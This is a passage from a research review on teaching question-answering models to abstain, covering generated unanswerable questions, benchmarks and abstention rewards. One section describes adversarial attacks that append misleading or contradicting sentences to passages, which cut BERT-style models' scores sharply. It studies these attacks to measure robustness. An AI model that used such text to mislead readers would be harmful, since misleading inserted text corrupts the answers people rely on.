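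Evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. Lee, in a student report at Stanford, deliberately biased a model towards abstaining and raised its F1 by 4.13 points. This works partly because a correct abstention always earns full marks, while a correct attempt at an answer may earn only some of them. But the model's F1 reached only 68.28, and Lee combined extra unanswerable examples with two changes to how the model makes predictions. *U-Net* (2018), which describes another early system for SQuAD 2.0, also adjusted the threshold because the training and test sets had different shares of unanswerable questions, but overall F1 improved only slightly.

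For BERT-large, tuning the threshold seems to have little effect. *BERT-large finetuned on squad v2*, a model description on Hugging Face, reports an F1 of 81.6 after training on the original data with the standard script and an unchanged threshold. The published figure with a tuned threshold is 81.9. These are different training runs, so the gap of 0.3 is only a rough guide, but it is far below 2.4. The untuned model also scored higher on unanswerable questions (83.5) than on answerable ones (79.6), which would be surprising if it hardly ever abstained.

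The other results also suggest that balance isn't the main cause:

- UNANSQ's questions bring the share much closer to 50% than the original data does, and F1 did not improve.
- Using both swaps moves the share from 51% to 59%, and F1 barely changed.
- In TyDiQA, 57% of the training questions were already unanswerable, against 49% in the development set. Antonym swaps pushed the share further away, to 61%, and F1 still rose by 9.3 points.
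- Liu and colleagues also used CRQDA to write new answerable questions, which lower the unanswerable share. Those raised RoBERTa-large by 0.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the unanswerable ones.

In the equal-size experiment, adding 10,000 questions from any of the generators brings the share of unanswerable training questions to 38%, so balance can't explain any difference between generators at that size. It could still explain some of the 1.6-point lead over CRQDA in the main comparison, where the shares were 51% and 66%. Adding 5,000 entity swaps raises the share only from 33% to 36%, which is equivalent to raising the threshold τ by about 0.11. A change that small should do very little, yet the swaps clearly improved performance on unanswerable questions, so the model probably learned something from the questions themselves.

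The experiment lacks a comparison with the same balance of answerable and unanswerable questions but no new questions. Gautam and colleagues could have shown the model each human-written unanswerable question twice, which would have brought the unanswerable share to 50.1%. If that had raised F1 by only a few tenths of a point, as the figures for BERT-large suggest it would, most of the 2.4-point gain would be due to the swaps.

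## Testing whether a model abstains, and whether the skill carries over

### Swaps as test questions

A program that makes unanswerable questions for training can also make them for a test. Rajpurkar and colleagues tried this in 2018 with Jia and Liang's word-replacement rules, but the test was too easy. They trained and tested three model architectures on three kinds of unanswerable question, each mixed with answerable questions from SQuAD. Crowdworkers wrote the first kind, and the rules produced the second. For the third, the researchers paired a question with a different paragraph from the same article, chosen for the words it shared with the question. About half the questions in each test set were answerable.

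| Source of the unanswerable questions | Best model's F1 |
|---|---|
| Word-replacement rules | 89.6 |
| Pairing with another paragraph | 83.0 |
| Crowdworkers | 67.6 |

To score 89.6, the model must have rejected at least 79% of the rule-made questions, even if it answered every other question perfectly. The true share was probably above 90%, because the same architecture scored only 85.8 on the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer. The test is of little use for comparing better models if a 2018 model already does this well.

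Gautam and colleagues take new names from the context, which removes one of the clues that made the older rules easy to spot. Their swaps may therefore make a harder test, but the team used them only for training, so the results don't show how hard that test would be.

Questions that are too easy for a test can still be useful in training. The same rules raised BERT-base by 1.1 points when Zhu and colleagues added their output to the training data. The model in the 2018 test had already trained on thousands of rule-made questions, but a model that has never seen one can still learn from them. The loss on an unanswerable question is roughly −log p, where p is the model's probability of abstaining. At p = 0.3 the loss is 1.2, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.01. The model therefore learns a good deal from easy questions at first and almost nothing later, which does little harm. A swapped question also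 has the same context as its seed question and nearly the same words, but the opposite label, so the model has to use the changed word to tell them apart.

### Scoring each swap with its seed question

Suppose someone generates 1,000 swaps and labels them all unanswerable. If the annotators' estimate holds, about 220 do have an answer in the context. A perfect reader would answer those 220, abstain on the other 780 and score 78%, while a model that always abstains would score 100%.

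Checking the questions by hand and dropping the 220 bad ones brings the perfect reader up to 100%, but the model that always abstains still ties with it. The test also needs questions that the model should answer, and the seed questions are the obvious choice. The score for N pairs can then be

S = (1/N) Σ Fᵢaᵢ,

where Fᵢ is the model's F1 on seed question i, and aᵢ is 1 if the model abstains on the swap and 0 if it answers. To earn the point for the Bermuda pair, a model must mark "five species of bats" for the native mammals and return nothing for the foreign ones.

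| Model | Swaps alone, unchecked | Swaps alone, checked | Pairs, unchecked | Pairs, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 78% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Always abstains | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers everything | 0–22% | 0% | 0–22% | 0% |

(The range for the last model depends on whether the test gives credit for a correct answer to a mislabelled swap. Under the formula above it gets none.)

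Scoring questions in pairs puts the perfect reader ahead, and the hand check makes a perfect score possible. The paired score is also stricter than the usual average. A model that knew every answer but abstained at random on half of all questions would average 50% on a balanced test but only 25% on pairs, because it would have to both answer the seed question and abstain on the swap by luck.

The three annotators in the 2023 paper agreed only moderately on which questions were unanswerable, so a cautious hand check would keep a swap only if every annotator found no answer. The rejected swaps are worth saving with their correct answers, because they can help show whether a model abstains whenever a question doesn't quite match the wording of the passage. One example is the question of whether fewer people in Kathmandu drink coffee or tea.

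Even a well-checked test built from swaps covers one narrow skill. A model trained on swaps may score high only because it has learned to recognise this sort of edit.

### Questions from outside Wikipedia

In their ethics statement, Gautam and colleagues write that teaching models to abstain improves the "robustness and reliability of QA systems". Their experiments don't test this broadly. SQuAD 2.0 and TyDiQA both use Wikipedia text, and the paper includes no adversarial attacks. Every training set kept the human-written unanswerable questions, so the results can't show what a model would learn from swaps alone. Because the swaps imitate SQuAD 2.0's questions, studies of that dataset provide the nearest evidence.

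Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested whether a model that abstains well on SQuAD 2.0 also does so elsewhere. They built a small dataset, ACE-whQA, from a collection of texts in which annotators had marked events. Each context is a single sentence, and each question asks where or when an event happened. The unanswerable questions come in two kinds:

- 250 "competitive" questions, for which the sentence contains something of the right type. "She went to Mexico after she lost her seat in the 1997 election" names a place, but doesn't answer "Where is the loss?"
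- 246 "non-competitive" questions, for which it contains nothing of the right type. "He was arrested for his crimes" includes no date or time that could answer "When was the arrest?"

They used BERT-large, the model in Gautam and colleagues' main comparison. After training on SQuAD 2.0, it scored 78.4 on that dataset's unanswerable questions, but on ACE-whQA it abstained on only 20.8% of the competitive questions and 28.5% of the non-competitive ones. A person would find both kinds easy.

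The low score on non-competitive questions may come from the design of SQuAD 2.0. Its paragraphs usually contain a plausible wrong answer, so the model was rarely trained on a context without one. Entity swaps usually keep a plausible wrong answer too, so adding them probably wouldn't provide the missing kind of example. Gautam and colleagues say their method may work less well on ACE-whQA.

A different kind of training did help. Sulem and colleagues first trained the model on MNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They then trained it on SQuAD 2.0 as before.

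| Training before SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0 F1 | Competitive | Non-competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 20.8 | 28.5 |
| MNLI, three labels | 81.9 | 46.4 | 75.6 |
| MNLI, contradiction or not | 82.6 | 26.0 | 47.2 |

The version with the best score on SQuAD 2.0 was far from the best on the new questions. Scores on SQuAD 2.0 differed by about as much as they did between the generators in the 2023 paper, so a gain of a point or two on SQuAD 2.0 is poor evidence of how a model will do on other text. However, ACE-whQA is small and covers only places and times, and scores on it vary a lot between studies. In a later experiment with standard SQuAD 2.0 training, even the smaller BERT-base scored 38.7 on the competitive questions and 52.3 on the others.

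### Replacing the human-written questions

In *AGent*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) trained models without any human-written unanswerable questions, the kind of experiment that is missing for swaps. Their program, also called AGent, pairs each unchanged SQuAD question with the ten other paragraphs that best match its words, which gives 975,520 candidates. Six trained models then try to answer them, and the program keeps a candidate only if at least two give an answer. This selects difficult questions, but also some that are answerable. To remove those, a last filter uses the models' confidence and 200 hand-labelled examples. About 50,000 questions remain.

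Three experts judged 10% of a sample to be answerable, and 6% after discussing their disagreements. Both rates are well below the 22% for swaps, though the judges and instructions differed. To achieve its low error rate, AGent needs six trained models and some hand labelling, neither of which the swap program needs.

The table shows average F1 across six models: the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT (a version of BERT trained to predict whole phrases). HotpotQA questions require facts from two paragraphs, and Natural Questions consists of real Google searches.

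| Test questions | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on AGent |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| AGent, unanswerable | 49.4 | 81.4 |
| HotpotQA, unanswerable | 86.3 | 90.0 |
| Natural Questions, unanswerable | 60.6 | 78.7 |
| SQuAD, answerable | 84.6 | 87.0 |
| HotpotQA, answerable | 51.1 | 63.3 |
| Natural Questions, answerable | 44.3 | 41.1 |

The abstract describes the two kinds of training as comparable "on multiple EQA benchmarks" (extractive question answering). That is fair for HotpotQA and Natural Questions, where AGent often did better, but not for SQuAD 2.0's own unanswerable questions, where the score fell by almost 50 points. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 also did badly on AGent's questions, though AGent had deliberately kept questions that similar models got wrong.

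So a model can learn to notice a small change in a question without learning to notice that a passage is irrelevant, or vice versa. Questions made by swaps closely resemble those in SQuAD 2.0, so they probably help most with the first skill. In a search system, the usual problem is a sensible question paired with the wrong passage, and AGent's questions are closer to that. Training on both kinds might work better than training on either alone, and both can be made from the same answerable questions.

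Another weakness of training on AGent was sensitivity to typing errors. A model that has learned to abstain can treat a misspelled question as unanswerable. When the researchers introduced typing errors into four words of each answerable question, RoBERTa-base's score fell from 88.6 to 34.5 after AGent training, and from 86.1 to 56.8 after SQuAD 2.0 training. After training on answerable questions alone, it fell only from 92.2 to 71.9.

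Gautam and colleagues could have run the same comparison by training on only the answerable questions and the swaps. The result would matter most to people whose dataset has no human-written unanswerable questions, because they have the most to gain from an easy way to generate them.

### Under attack

Training on unanswerable questions might also make a model more robust to misleading text. Tran, Do and colleagues tested this in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) by training BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT on either the original SQuAD or SQuAD 2.0. They then attacked answerable questions by adding a misleading sentence to the end of the passage, as Jia and Liang had done.

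The table shows F1 under attack. In the last column, the researchers removed the option to abstain.

| Model | Original SQuAD | SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

When an attack adds a sentence to the passage, models trained on SQuAD 2.0 seem to do worse than models trained on the original SQuAD, but they do better by 5 to 7 points if they have to answer. They had apparently learned to distrust the added sentence. Instead of going back to the rest of the passage, though, they switched from a correct answer to abstaining on 15% to 21% of the questions. With abstention turned off, they also did better under attack on average across five other datasets (42.3 against 39.3). This robustness is limited, because a system that must sometimes abstain can't use it by turning abstention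 off.

In a second attack that exploited this habit, the researchers turned the question into a statement with a false answer and put "not" before an adjective, so that the statement plainly contradicted the question. F1 fell by 57 to 61 points. Tran and colleagues suggest that the models find the sentence most like the question and abstain if that sentence doesn't fit the question, without using the rest of the passage.

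This is a concern for swaps because an antonym or entity swap produces a question that fits its best-matching sentence except for one word, and the label teaches the model to abstain. More such examples could help a model reject a misleading sentence, but they could also make it more likely to abstain without using the rest of the passage. A direct test would run both attacks on models trained with and without the swaps, and count how often each model abstains on a question it had answered correctly before the attack.

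Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, tried to break the habit by changing the model's training. BERT scores "no answer" at a special marker. Their new loss instead trains the model to give every span a low score when there is no answer, and the model abstains if its best span scores below zero. They also gave about 20% of the answerable questions a second, artificial answer, so that the model could no longer rely on only one place in the passage being relevant.

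They trained the base versions of the same three models on SQuAD 2.0 and averaged the results. The last row is the average drop in F1 under the two attacks, so lower is better.

| Measure | Standard | New loss only | New loss and second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable | 83.3 | 80.7 | 78.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 76.1 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| AGent, unanswerable | 47.3 | 61.7 | 65.7 |
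| Fall under attack | 40.7 | 41.3 | 13.2 |

The new loss accounts for 14.4 of the 18.4 points of improvement on AGent's questions. (The paper's text wrongly attributes all 18.4 to the loss alone.) It doesn't help against the attacks, where the whole improvement comes from the second answers. Together, the two changes lower scores on answerable questions by almost 5 points, a trade-off like the one Gautam and colleagues found with every generator.

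These results give some reason to doubt that more unanswerable questions of the same kind would make a model robust, because the largest improvement under attack came from changing the answerable questions. Tran and Kretchmar did not train on swaps, so it is unknown whether swaps would improve their method.

### Large language models

Most people now put their questions to large language models, which write an answer instead of marking a span. *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 test of 20 such models, includes SQuAD 2.0 questions, with an instruction to use only the given context. Its main measure is recall, the share of questions needing abstention on which the model abstains. A model that always abstained would score 1.0, so Kirichenko and colleagues also checked precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets.

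Averaged over all the datasets, recall ranged from 0.43 to 0.71. Llama 3.1 scored 0.66 with 8 billion parameters and 0.68 with 405 billion. Two comparisons show the effect of extra training in step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| The same with reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 0.81 | 0.46 |
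| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| The same with reasoning training (s1.1) | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The average loss of 24% in the paper's abstract is therefore in percentage points. In relative terms, the two models lost 30% and 39% of their abstentions. Their written reasoning often included doubts, but they still gave a definite answer. A system prompt instructing models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient raised recall with little loss of precision, so part of the problem may be that models lack information about what the user wants.

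These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the figures are not a guide to current systems. Kirichenko and colleagues followed a Llama model through its stages of training and found that learning from example conversations made it worse at abstaining when the context lacked a needed detail, as in SQuAD 2.0. They suspect that the examples contained too few questions of this kind and suggest adding more. Antonym and entity swaps would produce such questions with little effort, though a language model might need more varied ones.

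Other work changes the rewards that models receive in training. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess is never worse than abstaining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives abstaining a reward c between 0 and 1, so that answering is the better choice only if the chance of being right is above c. Standard reinforcement learning often handled this badly. In a maze game with a safe exit, one common method learned to take the exit every time at all tested values of c from 0.3 upwards. On mathematics problems, the same method could lead a language model to abstain every time, leaving it no successful attempts to learn from.

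Their solution is to maximise

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E),

where p_S is the probability of a correct answer and p_E that of a wrong one. If the model always abstains, p_S approaches 0 and its logarithm falls without limit, which pushes the model to try again. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and correct ones by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have abstained on at least 73% of the problems.

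Every AIME problem has an answer, so the model learns here to judge its own ability. With a swapped question, it must instead judge whether the passage contains the answer, because even a very capable model can't find a fact that isn't there.
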